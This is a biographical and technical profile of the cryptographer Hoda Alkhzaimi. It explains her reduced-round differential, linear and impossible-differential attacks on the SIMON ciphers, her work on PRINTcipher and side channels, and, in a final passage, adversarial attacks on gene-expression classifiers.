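# Hoda Alkhzaimi: Cryptographer and Security Researcher at NYU Abu Dhabi

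## Who is Hoda Alkhzaimi, and how did she come to cryptanalysis?

Hoda Alkhzaimi is an Emirati cryptographer at New York University Abu Dhabi, where she is a research assistant professor and associate vice provost for research translation and entrepreneurship. She still held both titles in February 2026, according to Emirates 247's *Dr. Hoda Alkhzaimi Appointed to the Academic Advisory Board* (2026). She became director of the university's interdisciplinary Center for Cyber Security in 2016. Her best-known research concerns SIMON, a family of ciphers that the US National Security Agency published in 2013. Her papers spell her name Alkhzaimi, though NYU Abu Dhabi uses Al Khzaimi.

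### Education

Alkhzaimi grew up in Fujairah, one of the seven emirates, according to NYU Abu Dhabi's *At the Forefront*. In a 2017 interview with The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, she said she spent some time at university on medicine before realising it was not her calling. She then found out that United Arab Emirates University offered information security, and switched. She gave no dates. She also said that as a pupil she had pressed for answers her teachers wanted to leave for later, and that she enjoyed "breaking down systems and building them up again". This resembles cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers or how close known attacks come to breaking them.

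After a Bachelor of Science in the Emirates, she specialised in cryptology during a master's degree in Grenoble, France, before going to Denmark. Quantum.Tech Qatar's *Hoda Alkhzaimi*, a speaker biography for a January 2025 conference in Doha, lists a master's in security, cryptology, information coding and mathematics from the Université de Grenoble and Université Joseph Fourier. Metaverse Safety Week's *Hoda Al Khzaimi* lists a master's in mathematics, cryptology and coding theory from INPG, Grenoble's polytechnic institute. These are probably two descriptions of one degree, since the subjects match and all the institutions are in Grenoble.

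Her doctoral project at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) ran from 15 November 2010 to 4 March 2015, according to the university's project record, *Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*. Her 140-page thesis, *Cryptanalysis of Selected Block Ciphers*, is dated December 2014, and DTU published it in 2016.

Her main supervisor was Lars Ramkilde Knudsen, a Danish cryptographer who had co-designed Serpent, a finalist in the competition that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Gregor Leander co-supervised the early part of the project. Both men had just helped design PRINTcipher, a cipher for printed radio tags, and in 2011 Alkhzaimi, Leander and two colleagues published an attack on it. She also visited the group of Vincent Rijmen, one of the two designers of AES, in Leuven, Belgium. DTU lists Christian Rechberger, Bart Preneel and Thomas Johansson as her examiners. She learned to attack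 ciphers from people who also designed them, which is usual in the field because designers have to try every known attack on a new cipher before anyone else does.

Emirates Advanced Investments, an investment company back home in Abu Dhabi, gave her a scholarship. This fits the funding entry in the Danish record, "Stipendie fra udlandet" (a scholarship from abroad).

### Work before 2016

Her working life before 2016 is much harder to establish than her studies, because the evidence is a press release, an interview and several speaker biographies. These sources give conflicting accounts of what kind of career it was.

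When NYU Abu Dhabi announced her appointment in October 2016, it presented her as a security researcher. The university wrote that she had held several research and development posts in cyber security and cryptology over the previous ten years, and had headed a research and development department for those subjects in "numerous national initiatives" in the UAE, which it did not name. It was still writing "the past ten years" in February 2018, so the figure is evidently a round one. Her NYU Abu Dhabi staff profile, *Hoda Al Khzaimi*, describes the same career without the number, as does the World Economic Forum's *Hoda Al Khzaimi*. The two profiles share whole sentences because they are copies of one text, so they give the account no independent support.

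At business and technology events, organisers have introduced her as an investor instead. Quantum.Tech Qatar said she spent the first 12 years of her career in sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, developing long-term assets in "advanced industries, sciences, and new economic zones". Metaverse Safety Week credited her with 17 years in industrialization and economic development, including work on turning around struggling projects, and the Inspiring UAE Women Podcast used the same figure. The Milken Institute's *Hoda Al Khzaimi* also begins with technology investments and turnarounds. TII's *Alkhzaimi, Hoda*, written for a cryptography seminar at Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, combines the two versions. It still lists her as head of the security research department, but places her other posts in the "technology development sector".

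The two careers cover the same years, so one cannot simply have followed the other. Counting back ten years from October 2016 gives 2006. In January 2025, Quantum.Tech Qatar credited her with "over two decades of experience", which would mean that her career began by about 2005 and that its first 12 years lasted until about 2016 or 2017. Her Danish doctorate, which took more than four years, falls within both periods.

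Both descriptions could still be true. State funds own technology companies, which may well have security research departments, so the same job could be described as investment to one audience and cryptology to another. The scholarship shows that at least one Emirati investment company was willing to pay for a cryptologist's training, although a scholarship is not a job. But this explanation is a guess. None of the biographies names an employer or gives dates for any post before 2016, and the ten years of research and the 12 years in sovereign wealth funds both remain unconfirmed. The doctorate is the only part of this period with dates published by the institution concerned.

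### Block ciphers

Her doctoral research was about block ciphers, which are algorithms that encrypt data in fixed-size blocks under a secret key. The smallest block size in the SIMON family is 32 bits, which gives 2^32 possible blocks, or about 4.3 billion. Each key maps every plaintext block to its own ciphertext block, and such a mapping is called a permutation. Designers assume that an attacker knows the whole algorithm, so secrecy depends entirely on the key. To someone without the key, a good cipher should look like a permutation picked at random. A test that tells the two apart is called a distinguisher.

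Ciphers get their strength from repeating a simple operation many times. Each pass is called a round and uses a different round key, which the cipher computes from the main key. A single round is easy to undo, but undoing several dozen may be infeasible. Lightweight ciphers, which serve devices with little memory, power or chip area, such as RFID tags and sensors, often use a round that needs very few resources and repeat it many times.

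The usual way to mix in a key is XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. So 1011 XOR 0110 is 1101. Applying the same string a second time restores the original, and this is what makes the Feistel structure work. A Feistel cipher splits the block into a left half L and a right half R. In each round it transforms one half and adds the result to the other half by XOR, and then the halves swap places. In SIMON's version, with F for the transformation and k for the round key, a round is:

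new left half = R XOR F(L) XOR k

new right half = L

To decrypt, the receiver takes the new right half, which is the old L, computes F(L) again, and XORs it and k with the other half to recover R. The receiver never has to run F backwards, so the designer can choose almost any F, including one that takes very little computation.

F has to contain something other than XOR. In a cipher that only moved bits around and XORed them, every ciphertext bit would be an XOR of some plaintext bits and key bits. An attacker could write these relations as linear equations and solve them for the key. SIMON's designers avoided this with AND, which gives 1 only when both input bits are 1. Most attacks on the cipher depend mainly on how well the attacker can predict the ANDs' outputs.

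### Differential and linear attacks

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir introduced differential cryptanalysis to the public in 1990. The attacker obtains the encryptions of two plaintexts that differ in a chosen way and tracks how that difference passes through the cipher's rounds.

For example, the four-bit inputs 1011 and 1001 have an XOR of 0010, meaning that they differ only in the third bit. XORing both with the key 0110 gives 1101 and 1111, whose difference is again 0010. The key cancels out when the two results are compared, so the difference is the same for every key, and the attacker can follow it through this step without knowing the key. ANDing these results with 0110 gives 0100 and 0110, which still differ by 0010. ANDing them with 0100 instead gives 0100 in both cases, so the difference disappears. The difference remains only if the third bit of the other input is 1, and an attacker who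 cannot see that bit will predict the outcome correctly half the time.

Over many rounds these uncertainties multiply. If a predicted path for the difference, which cryptanalysts call a characteristic, depends on ten independent bits of this kind, one pair of plaintexts in 2^10, or 1,024, will follow it. Attackers see only the plaintexts and ciphertexts, never the steps between, so it doesn't matter to them which path a pair took. They can add up the probabilities of all the paths with the same starting and ending differences. The total, the probability of the differential, is sometimes far higher than that of the best single path.

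To recover a key, the attacker uses a differential that stops short of the last rounds. If it covers 12 rounds of a 14-round cipher, for example, the attacker collects enough pairs, guesses the relevant bits of the last two round keys, and decrypts the ciphertexts back to round 12 under each guess. The right guess should produce the predicted difference more often than the wrong ones. One variation, the truncated differential, fixes only some bits of the difference. Another, the impossible differential, is a difference that can never occur, so any guess that produces it must be wrong.

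Linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993, needs no chosen differences. It uses XOR relations among plaintext, ciphertext and key bits that hold more or less often than chance. AND again provides the opening. Of the four possible pairs of input bits, three give 0, so an attacker who replaces an AND by a constant 0 is right with probability 3/4. The bias, or distance from an even chance, is 1/4. A relation that relies on two independent replacements of this sort is right when both are right or both are wrong:

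3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8

The bias has fallen to 1/8, and each further AND halves it again. The number of plaintexts needed to detect a bias grows as one over its square, so each halving roughly quadruples the number the attack needs.

Some attacks work only against weak keys, which make a cipher much easier to attack than most keys do. Such an attack matters less if weak keys are rare, because a user who picks a key at random will almost never pick one.

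### Counting the cost, and why attackers remove rounds

Cryptanalysts measure an attack by its data complexity and its time complexity. Data complexity is the number of plaintext-ciphertext pairs the attacker must obtain, and time complexity is the amount of computation, usually counted in encryptions. They write both as powers of two, so adding 1 to the exponent doubles the number and adding 10 multiplies it by about a thousand.

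Researchers compare an attack's running time with that of exhaustive search, in which the attacker tries every key. For a 64-bit key, that takes up to 2^64 encryptions. Any faster method counts as an attack, even one that takes 2^63 and saves only half the work, though such a result may have no practical use. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key by exhaustive search in 56 hours. At the same speed, a 64-bit key would have taken up to 256 times as long.

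The block size limits how much data an attacker can use. A 32-bit cipher has only 2^32 plaintexts, which make 2^31 pairs with any given difference. If a differential has a probability well below 2^-31, the attacker can encrypt every possible block and still not expect to see it once.

That limit is why so much research, including Alkhzaimi's, concerns reduced-round attacks, which target versions of a cipher with fewer rounds than the one people use. Each extra round makes a differential less probable or a linear bias smaller, until the attack needs more data than exists or more time than exhaustive search. Reduced-round attacks expose no actual messages, but researchers use them to measure a cipher's safety margin. If the best attack reaches 20 rounds of a 32-round cipher, the margin is 12 rounds.

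Security margins shrink as attacks improve. In 1990 Biham and Shamir could beat exhaustive search on versions of the Data Encryption Standard, then the American standard cipher, with up to 15 of its 16 rounds. Two years later they had an attack on all 16, although it needed 2^47 chosen plaintexts. Matsui's linear attack needed only 2^43 known plaintexts, and in 1994 he carried it out on a dozen workstations in 50 days. A margin reflects only the attacks published so far, so it can be badly misleading for a new cipher, which few people have tried to break.

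## What did her doctoral work show about the SIMON ciphers?

Alkhzaimi and her co-authors found attacks on about half the rounds of every SIMON version they examined, but none of her attacks broke full SIMON. They also found that the smallest version looks far stronger than it is when judged only by the single most likely path a difference can take through the cipher.

### A cipher without a security analysis

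According to the NSA, a team in its Research Directorate began work on SIMON and a related family, SPECK, in 2011 because the US government might need lightweight ciphers. The agency published both in the summer of 2013. The design paper gave detailed performance figures for hardware and software but no security analysis. Designers of a new cipher usually publish their own attempts to break it, so outside researchers had an unusual amount of work to do, on a cipher from an agency that also breaks ciphers.

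Alkhzaimi and Martin Lauridsen, a fellow doctoral student at DTU, set out to supply some of the missing analysis in *Cryptanalysis of the SIMON Family of Block Ciphers* (2013). The family has ten versions, each named after its block size and key size in bits. Simon32/64, the smallest, encrypts 32-bit blocks under a 64-bit key in 32 rounds, and Simon128/256, the largest, has 72 rounds. All ten use the same transformation F on half a block:

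F(x) = (x rotated left by 8 AND x rotated left by 1) XOR (x rotated left by 2)

Rotating left by 2 moves every bit two places to the left, and bits pushed past the left end come back on the right. In Simon32/64 each half has 16 bits, numbered here from 0 on the right to 15 on the left.

Suppose two inputs to F differ only in bit 0. The rotation by 2 carries the difference to output bit 2, which always flips. The other two rotations carry it into the ANDs at output bits 1 and 8. Output bit 1 flips only if input bit 9 is 1, and output bit 8 flips only if input bit 7 is 1. To the attacker, bits 1 and 8 each flip with probability 1/2, so the four possible output differences each have probability 1/4.

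Differences can also cancel over several rounds. The table shows one possible path, which starts from a difference in bit 0 of the right half and assumes that no AND output flips.

| After round | Bits that differ, left half | Bits that differ, right half | Probability of this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 and 4 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 and 4 | 1/16 |

In round 4, the two differing bits in the left half feed four ANDs, so the step has probability 1/16. F flips bits 2 and 6, and the flip in bit 2 cancels the difference already in the right half. The whole path has probability 1/256. Cancellations like this keep the number of differing bits small, so the path passes through few uncertain ANDs.

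### The differential attack on 16 rounds

Alkhzaimi and Lauridsen used a branch-and-bound search to find a good differential. The program starts from a chosen difference and lists the differences that can follow it after one round, then does the same for each of those, forming a tree of paths. Because the tree grows too quickly to explore in full, the program abandons a branch once its probability drops too low. It then adds up the probabilities of the paths that arrive at the same final difference.

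For Simon32/64, the search found a 12-round differential with a probability above 2^-29.481. This is a lower bound because the abandoned branches may contain more paths to the same result.

They then added two rounds before the differential without lowering its probability. Two features of SIMON allow this sort of extension. In the first round, F acts on half of the plaintext before any key enters, so the attacker can compute its output and choose plaintexts that produce the required difference. In any round where the left half carries no difference, F receives the same input for both texts in the pair, so the difference passes through with certainty.

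The attack adds two more rounds at the end to recover the key, for a total of 2 + 12 + 2 = 16 rounds. The attacker collects about 2^29.481 (750 million) pairs of plaintexts and expects one of them to follow the differential. If the true probability were equal to the lower bound, there would be a 37% chance that no pair followed it.

Most wrong pairs are easy to discard. Because of the Feistel structure, the attacker can compute the difference between the left halves after round 14 from the two ciphertexts, without knowing any key bits. A wrong pair has the required 16-bit difference with probability about 2^-16, so about 2^13.481 pairs (roughly 11,400) remain. For each of these, the attacker tries all 2^16 values of the last round key, decrypts two rounds and checks whether the rest of the predicted difference appears.

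Alkhzaimi and Lauridsen put the time at 2^26.481 encryptions, and the arithmetic bears this out:

2^13.481 pairs × 2^16 keys × 2/16 = 2^26.481

The factor 2/16 is there because decrypting two rounds takes an eighth of the work of a 16-round encryption. The count understates the attacker's work, though. It treats each pair as one decryption, and counting both ciphertexts would double it. It also leaves out encrypting the chosen plaintexts, which takes more work than the analysis, and covers only the 16-bit last round key. The attacker still has to find the other 48 bits of the key, for instance by stripping off the last round and repeating the procedure on the shorter cipher. Even with all this added, the attack takes far less work than trying 2^64 keys.

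The same approach gave attacks on 50% to 56% of the rounds in the larger versions, from 18 of 36 rounds for Simon48/96 to 40 of 72 for Simon128/256.

### Many weak paths

The most likely single path through those 12 rounds has a probability of about 2^-36, so an attacker using all 2^31 available pairs would have only a 3% chance of seeing it once. The differential as a whole is about 90 times as likely, so nearly three of those pairs should follow it. Roughly 99% of its probability comes from the other paths.

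Cryptanalysts call this clustering, and SIMON's simple round makes it more likely. An AND may flip an extra bit in one round, and F may flip the same bit back two rounds later. The pair can then still arrive at the same difference by a different path. A great many such paths exist, and each adds to the probability of the differential.

To argue that a cipher resists differential attacks, designers often show that no single path is likely enough to be useful. That argument would have made SIMON seem more resistant to these attacks than it was.

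Leurent, Pernot and Schrottenloher (2021), in *Clustering Effect in Simon and Simeck*, later found a more systematic way to do the sum. They took all the paths whose differing bits stay inside a fixed window of each half and computed their combined probability by repeated matrix multiplication, rather than listing paths one by one. Their clearest example is Simeck, an academic variant of SIMON with different rotations. The best path through 27 rounds of its 64-bit version has probability 2^-70. Earlier researchers had found a differential at 2^-60.75, and the new method raised its bound to 2^-56.06, more than 10,000 times the probability of the best path. Computing 30 rounds with an 18-bit window took about a week on a 48-core machine with a terabyte of memory.

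### Impossible differentials

Alkhzaimi and Lauridsen also attacked 14 rounds of Simon32/64 with impossible differentials. Cryptanalysts usually find such a differential by following one difference forwards from the plaintext and another backwards from the ciphertext, keeping only what is certain, until the two contradict each other.

SIMON spreads differences slowly enough for this to be done by hand. If two inputs again differ only in bit 0 of the right half, then after five rounds most bits of the left half may or may not differ, but bit 8 certainly differs and bits 1 and 15 certainly do not. Decryption has the same structure as encryption, so working backward from a one-bit difference in the output gives the same pattern in reverse, shifted according to which bit the attacker chose. If the output difference is in bit 7 of the left half, the backward calculation shows that bit 8 of that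 same intermediate word cannot differ, which contradicts the forward calculation. No pair with this input difference can therefore have this output difference 11 rounds later.

An attacker adds rounds before and after such a stretch of rounds, guesses the key bits needed to compute the differences at its ends, and rejects every guess that produces the impossible difference, until few enough keys remain to try one by one. An ordinary differential attack does the opposite and looks for the key that produces the expected difference most often.

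The two researchers ran this attack ten times. They expected 1% of the 65,536 possible last round keys, or about 655, to survive. The actual share ranged from 0.52% to 8.02%, or about 340 to 5,260 keys. The method works, since even the worst run eliminated more than 90% of the keys. But that run left eight times as many candidates to check as the theory predicted, and ten runs are too few to tell how often this happens.

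### Linear attacks with co-authors

Alkhzaimi, Lauridsen and six others extended the earlier work in *Cryptanalysis of SIMON Variants with Connections* (Alizadeh et al., 2014). They took the impossible differential analysis to 22 of 72 rounds for Simon128/256, but warned that some of these observations are not attacks by themselves. Their main contribution was in linear cryptanalysis, where they used a connection between linear and differential paths to apply results from one kind of attack to the other.

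The connection comes from the AND in F. A difference in one input bit of F affects two ANDs, and each possible outcome has probability 1/4. To predict one output bit of F, a linear attack replaces a single AND with 0, an approximation with a bias of 1/4. Doubling the bias gives the correlation, 1/2, whose square is also 1/4. The squared correlation determines how much data a linear attack needs, much as the probability does for a differential attack, so each step increases the data needed by about the same factor in both attacks. A good differential path therefore suggests a good linear one with the order of the bits reversed.

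With this method, Alizadeh and colleagues reached 35 of the 72 rounds of Simon128/256, using 2^123 plaintexts. They covered more rounds than any earlier linear attack on the family, and their experiments on small versions confirmed the predicted bias. However, when Leurent and colleagues reviewed later attacks on Simeck that depended on the correspondence, they cautioned that it is not exact.

In her thesis, Alkhzaimi reported a linear attack on 21 rounds of Simon32/64, five more than the 2013 differential attack. In *Improved Linear Cryptanalysis of Reduced-Round SIMON-32 and SIMON-48*, presented at INDOCRYPT 2015, she and several co-authors found a linear approximation over 14 rounds of the 32-bit version and used it to attack 23 rounds. They also attacked 24 rounds of Simon48/96.

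### How far others have gone

In June 2014, before Alkhzaimi had finished her thesis, *Differential Attacks on Reduced SIMON Versions with Dynamic Key-guessing Techniques* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) beat the best previous results on all ten versions by 2 to 4 rounds. Some of those earlier records already belonged to other researchers. The new technique also exploits the AND. If one input is 0, the output is 0 regardless of the other input, so the attacker need not guess the key bits that affect the other input. Wang and colleagues carried out a 19-round attack on the 32-bit version on an ordinary PC. Chen and Wang (2015), in *Improved Linear Hull Attack on Round-Reduced Simon with Dynamic Key-guessing Techniques*, applied the idea to linear attacks and set new records for most versions. Both groups wrote that full SIMON remained secure.

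Progress on Simon32/64 has since been slow. In *On Boomerang Attacks on Quadratic Feistel Ciphers*, Bonnetain and Lallemand (2023) listed a 24-round attack as the longest against a single key. It requires the encryption of every possible block and 2^63 steps, half as many as trying every key. Their own attack reached 25 rounds in the related-key setting, where the attacker also obtains encryptions under other keys that differ from the target in a known way. This is a much stronger assumption, and few real systems would allow such access.

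Bonnetain and Lallemand also checked earlier boomerang attacks, which join two short differentials to cover more rounds of the cipher. They proved several of these attacks invalid, including published ones on 18 and 22 rounds of Simon32/64. The researchers who proposed them had assumed that the two differentials behave independently, but in a cipher as simple as SIMON they don't. Claims about reduced-round attacks often take too much computation to test in full, so it counts in favour of Alkhzaimi's papers that she and her colleagues ran experiments where they could.

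On the larger versions, Leurent and colleagues used clustering to attack 45 of 54 rounds of Simon96/144, where the previous best was 38, and 56 of 72 rounds of Simon128/256. In July 2025, Chakraborty, Sahoo and colleagues reported attacks on 25 rounds of Simon48/96 and 32 of Simon64/128 in *An Automated Model to Search For Differential Meet-In-The-Middle Attack*. A meet-in-the-middle attack computes forwards from the plaintext and backwards from the ciphertext with different parts of the key, and keeps the combinations whose results match. The differential version does this with pairs of messages.

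| Version | Full rounds | Alkhzaimi and Lauridsen, differential | Later single-key attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon32/64 | 32 | 16 | 24, listed by Bonnetain and Lallemand |
| Simon48/96 | 36 | 18 | 25, Chakraborty and colleagues |
| Simon64/128 | 44 | 24 | 32, Chakraborty and colleagues |
| Simon96/144 | 54 | 29 | 45, Leurent and colleagues |
| Simon128/256 | 72 | 40 | 56, Leurent and colleagues |

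Some of the figures in the last column are probably one or two rounds out of date. In October 2025, Michel, M'foukh and Naya-Plasencia announced better single-key attacks on most versions of SIMON in *Differential Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks on Feistel Ciphers*. Nearly all of these attacks cover one or two more rounds than the previous best, but they would still fall short of the full number of rounds in every version. The longest attacks are also far from practical. Attacking 56 rounds of Simon128/256 would take 2^126 plaintexts and 2^249 steps.

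Researchers have also reduced the data needed to attack versions with fewer rounds. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) describes a neural network trained to recognise pairs in which one text is a rotated and slightly altered copy of the other. With about 57,000 chosen plaintexts, a 14-round attack based on it found the key in all 100 trials, and a 15-round attack succeeded in 75 of 100. The 2013 attack covered one more round but needed about 1.5 billion plaintexts. The comparison is not quite fair, since rotational-XOR attacks generally assume related keys.

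### Rejection and adoption by ISO

The United States proposed SIMON and SPECK to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in the fall of 2014, for its general standard on lightweight block ciphers. The NSA told the committee that it knew of no way for itself or anyone else to exploit either cipher, and that it had certified the 128/256 versions for national security systems. Several delegations distrusted the agency, and the missing design rationale added to their distrust. After years of argument, ISO rejected both ciphers in April 2018. By then many groups had published attacks on SIMON, but none of the attacks broke all the rounds of any version.

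A few months later, SIMON entered an ISO standard through a different committee, which deals with radio tags. In October 2018, ISO (2018) published a SIMON suite for securing the radio link between RFID tags and their readers. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* described this as especially important to RAIN, an industry alliance that promotes long-range RFID. According to Bonnetain and Lallemand, the suite included five of the larger versions and left out Simon32/64, the version Alkhzaimi studied most closely. ISO (2026) replaced that edition with a second one in March 2026, so SIMON is still part of a current international standard.

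## What else has her research found?

Two years before the NSA published SIMON, Alkhzaimi helped break the full version of a cipher for radio tags, though the attack worked only for about one key in 268 million. In 2015 she and seven co-authors proved links among three methods of attacking ciphers. At NYU Abu Dhabi she has worked more on the chips that run ciphers and on the security of machine learning.

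### PRINTcipher and the invariant subspace attack

*A Cryptanalysis of PRINTcipher* (2011), which Alkhzaimi co-wrote with Leander, Abdelraheem and Erik Zenner, describes an attack on all 48 rounds of PRINTcipher-48, the smaller version of the cipher. PRINTcipher-48 encrypts 48-bit blocks under an 80-bit key. To save space, PRINTcipher's designers used the same key in every round. The best earlier attack covered fewer than half of the 48 rounds and needed the encryption of every possible block.

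A round begins by XORing the block with 48 bits of the key. It then moves every bit to a new position and XORs a round counter into a few bits at the end of the block. The other 32 key bits determine how the bits in each group of three change places. Finally, each group goes through an S-box, a small table that replaces one three-bit value with another.

Suppose that 16 of the 48 bits have certain values and the rest are free. In the first quarter of the block the pattern is 00x x10 xxx xxx, where x can be 0 or 1, and the other three quarters repeat it. This is what happens to the first quarter in one round under a weak key:

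| Step | First 12 bits |
|---|---|
| Start of the round | 00x x10 xxx xxx |
| XOR with the key | 01x x01 xxx xxx |
| Bits move to new positions | 00x 11x xxx xxx |
| Bits change places within groups | 00x x11 xxx xxx |
| S-boxes | 00x x10 xxx xxx |

The round ends with the pattern it started with. The S-box leaves 000 and 001 unchanged and turns 011 and 111 into 110 and 010, so 00x stays 00x and x11 becomes x10. The round counter doesn't change any of the fixed bits. Every round uses the same key, so the pattern persists however many rounds are added.

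In general, let E be the round without its key, + mean XOR, and U be a set of blocks that is closed under XOR. Suppose E maps U + c to U + d for some constants c and d. If the key is in U + c + d, adding it maps U + d to U + c, and E maps that back to U + d. The set U + d is the invariant subspace that gives the attack its name.

To test for a weak key, the attacker encrypts a few plaintexts that have the pattern and checks whether the ciphertexts have it too. Under any other key, a ciphertext has the pattern by chance about once in 65,536 times, so fewer than five chosen plaintexts are enough. An attacker who can't choose the plaintexts needs about 65,536 times as many, because few of them will have the pattern.

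This pattern requires specific values for 16 bits in the XOR part of the key and sets conditions on the other part equivalent to fixing 13 bits, which leaves 2^51 weak keys. A related family of patterns adds another 2^51.

| Version | All keys | Weak keys | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRINTcipher-48 | 2^80 | 2^52 | 1 in 268 million |
| PRINTcipher-96 | 2^160 | 2^102 | 1 in 288 quadrillion |

A single user is unlikely to pick a weak key, but a manufacturer that printed ten billion tags, each with its own random 80-bit key, would produce about 37 with weak keys. The attack is serious for those tags because, once the pattern above shows up, only 2^51 keys remain, 1/32 of the 2^56 that the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine was built to search in 1998. A later paper, *Full analysis of PRINTcipher with respect to invariant subspace attack*, gave a more efficient way to recover the key.

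The attack also exposed a weakness in how cryptanalysts estimate security. They usually multiply a differential path's probabilities across rounds and assume that nearly every key behaves like the average one. Leander and colleagues found a truncated differential path through PRINTcipher-48 that has probability 2^-16 under a weak key and zero under every other key, for any number of rounds from two up. The average over all keys is 2^-16 × 2^-29 = 2^-45, which is not the actual probability for any key. This average also stays the same as designers add rounds, although the usual calculation predicts that it would shrink.

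Alkhzaimi and her co-authors also proposed a repair that needs no extra hardware. Every such pattern fixes two of the same three bits near the end of the block, so XORing part of the round counter into those three bits would be enough. They also tried the method on NOEKEON, a 16-round cipher with a constant round key, but its stronger mixing step defeated attacks that only fix certain bits. They left open whether more general subspaces would work. Later researchers made the search for such subspaces less dependent on one design, and *A generic approach to invariant subspace attacks* applied it to the ciphers Robin, iSCREAM and Zorro.

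### Links among three kinds of attack

Cryptanalysts have so many methods that designers struggle to check a new cipher against all of them. *Links among Impossible Differential, Integral and Zero Correlation Linear Cryptanalysis* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2015) showed that some of these checks overlap. Vincent Rijmen, whose group Alkhzaimi had visited in Leuven, co-wrote the paper.

Alkhzaimi had already used impossible differentials against SIMON. An integral attack encrypts a structured set of plaintexts and tests a property of all the outputs together, such as whether certain bits XOR to 0. A zero-correlation attack uses an XOR relation between input and output bits that has zero bias, meaning it holds for exactly half of all inputs.

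The theorem connecting impossible differentials with zero correlation applies to structures, which are cipher designs with unspecified S-boxes. Every structure has a dual, which differs from it in the linear layer, the step that mixes bits only by moving and XORing them. Sun and colleagues proved that a structure has a given impossible differential if and only if its dual has the matching zero-correlation relation, so finding one gives the other without a new search.

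Their proof also showed that an existing search program, by Wu and Wang, finds every impossible differential of two common kinds of structure. If it finds none for a given number of rounds, a designer knows that none exists. But this guarantee covers only the structure, and the particular S-boxes in a real cipher could create impossible differentials of their own.

According to the other theorem, a zero-correlation relation always gives an integral distinguisher, while only a special kind of integral gives a zero-correlation relation. A toy cipher with four-bit blocks shows why the first direction works. It has 16 inputs. Suppose input bit a and output bit b agree for exactly eight of them. Let p be the number of inputs with a = 0 and b = 1, and q the number with a = 1 and b = 1. The cipher is a permutation, so b is 1 for half the inputs:

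p + q = 8

The two bits differ for the other eight inputs, which are the p inputs with a = 0 and b = 1 and the 8 − q inputs with a = 1 and b = 0:

p + (8 − q) = 8

So p and q are both 4. An attacker who encrypts the eight inputs with a = 0 sees b = 1 exactly four times, whatever the key. A random permutation does this only 38% of the time, and much less often with blocks of realistic size.

With this result, Sun and colleagues extended the known integral distinguishers of Feistel structures by one round. They built an eight-round distinguisher for Camellia, a Japanese cipher with at least 18 rounds, but only for a version without the key-dependent functions that the real cipher inserts between some rounds. Their other distinguishers covered 12 of the 32 rounds of the Chinese cipher SMS4 and 24 of the 48 rounds of CAST-256. The CAST-256 distinguisher led to the best key-recovery attack then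 known on a reduced version of that cipher, excluding attacks that need weak keys.

Together, the two theorems show that an impossible differential of a structure gives an integral distinguisher of its dual over the same number of rounds. A substitution-permutation network alternates S-boxes with a linear layer P, and its dual replaces P with (P^-1)^T, the transpose of the inverse. If P only moves bits around, its inverse is its transpose, so (P^-1)^T = P and the structure is its own dual. Both distinguishers then apply to the same cipher. PRESENT, a well-known lightweight cipher, has a linear layer of this kind.

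### From ciphers to chips

Alkhzaimi's research at NYU Abu Dhabi began close to her doctoral subject. *Cryptanalysis of 1-Round KECCAK* is dated July 2018 in MaRDI portal's *List of research outcomes*. Keccak is the basis of the SHA-3 standard for hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint. Like SIMON, it uses the AND operation to prevent attackers from describing it entirely with linear equations. The standard version has 24 rounds, so an attack on one round is far from threatening it.

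She then turned to side channels. A side-channel attack exploits information that a cryptographic device leaks unintentionally (Galli, 2026, *Deep Learning Against Obfuscation*). Power consumption is a common source. A chip uses slightly different amounts of power for different values, often depending on how many of their bits are 1. The attacker records the power used during many encryptions, guesses a small part of the key, and predicts the values the chip would have processed under that guess. Predictions from the right guess should match the measurements best.

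This lets the attacker find the key in pieces. The 128-bit version of AES has a 16-byte key, and each byte has 256 possible values, so an attacker who can test bytes separately has 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses to check. Exhaustive search would take up to 2^128 guesses. Using many rounds gives little protection, because the attacker can measure the first one.

SPARX-64/128 illustrates the difference. The cipher has 24 rounds of addition, rotation and XOR, and its designers proved limits on how useful any differential or linear path could be. *Differential cryptanalysis of round reduced Sparx-64/128* reached 16 rounds, with one attack needing 2^32 chosen ciphertexts and about 2^93 encryptions. The designers' proofs don't cover what a chip leaks while running the cipher. *Side channel analysis of SPARX-64/128* (2020), which Alkhzaimi co-wrote for the AFRICACRYPT 2019 conference, addressed both the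 leakage and countermeasures. A common countermeasure is masking, which splits each secret value into random shares so that no single measurement depends on the value itself. Masking is awkward for ciphers like SPARX because shares that combine by XOR are hard to use in addition.

An attack of this kind also needs a good model of the leakage. Counting the bits that are 1 is only a rough approximation, since the gates on a chip use different amounts of power. *TPL: Power Leakage Model Based on Technology Library*, from AFRICACRYPT 2025, uses a more detailed source, a chip manufacturer's catalogue of its basic circuits with data on their speed and power use. Such a model could in principle help designers find leaks before they build the chip.

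Ramesh and Alkhzaimi (2025) combined the two halves of her research in *DHABI FRAMEWORK*, which presents a hybrid approach to "overcoming resistance" against statistical cryptanalysis and side-channel analysis. The wording suggests a combined attack on designs that resist each method separately, although designers could also use such an attack to test a cipher.

The bibliographic database CSAuthors lists at least 21 works by Alkhzaimi from 2011 to 2025, including a 2024 paper on deep learning for side-channel analysis and several on encryption for cloud computing and connected devices. *MAVPro*, from 2020, is about checking aircraft position broadcasts with as few ground sensors as possible. These broadcasts carry no cryptographic proof of who sent them, so an attacker with a radio can report an aircraft that doesn't exist.

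### Fooling models that read genetic data

In *FIMBA*, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024) attacked machine learning models that classify biological samples by gene expression, a measure of how active each gene is. They used 18,673 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas and two related collections for cancer, and 50,000 lung cells for COVID-19. They trained five common types of model on each dataset, two based on decision trees and three on neural networks.

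To alter a sample, the attack finds the most similar sample that the model already gets wrong. It then ranks the genes with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output. It moves the values of the most important genes most of the way towards those of the misclassified sample, so the altered sample should look like one of the model's ordinary mistakes.

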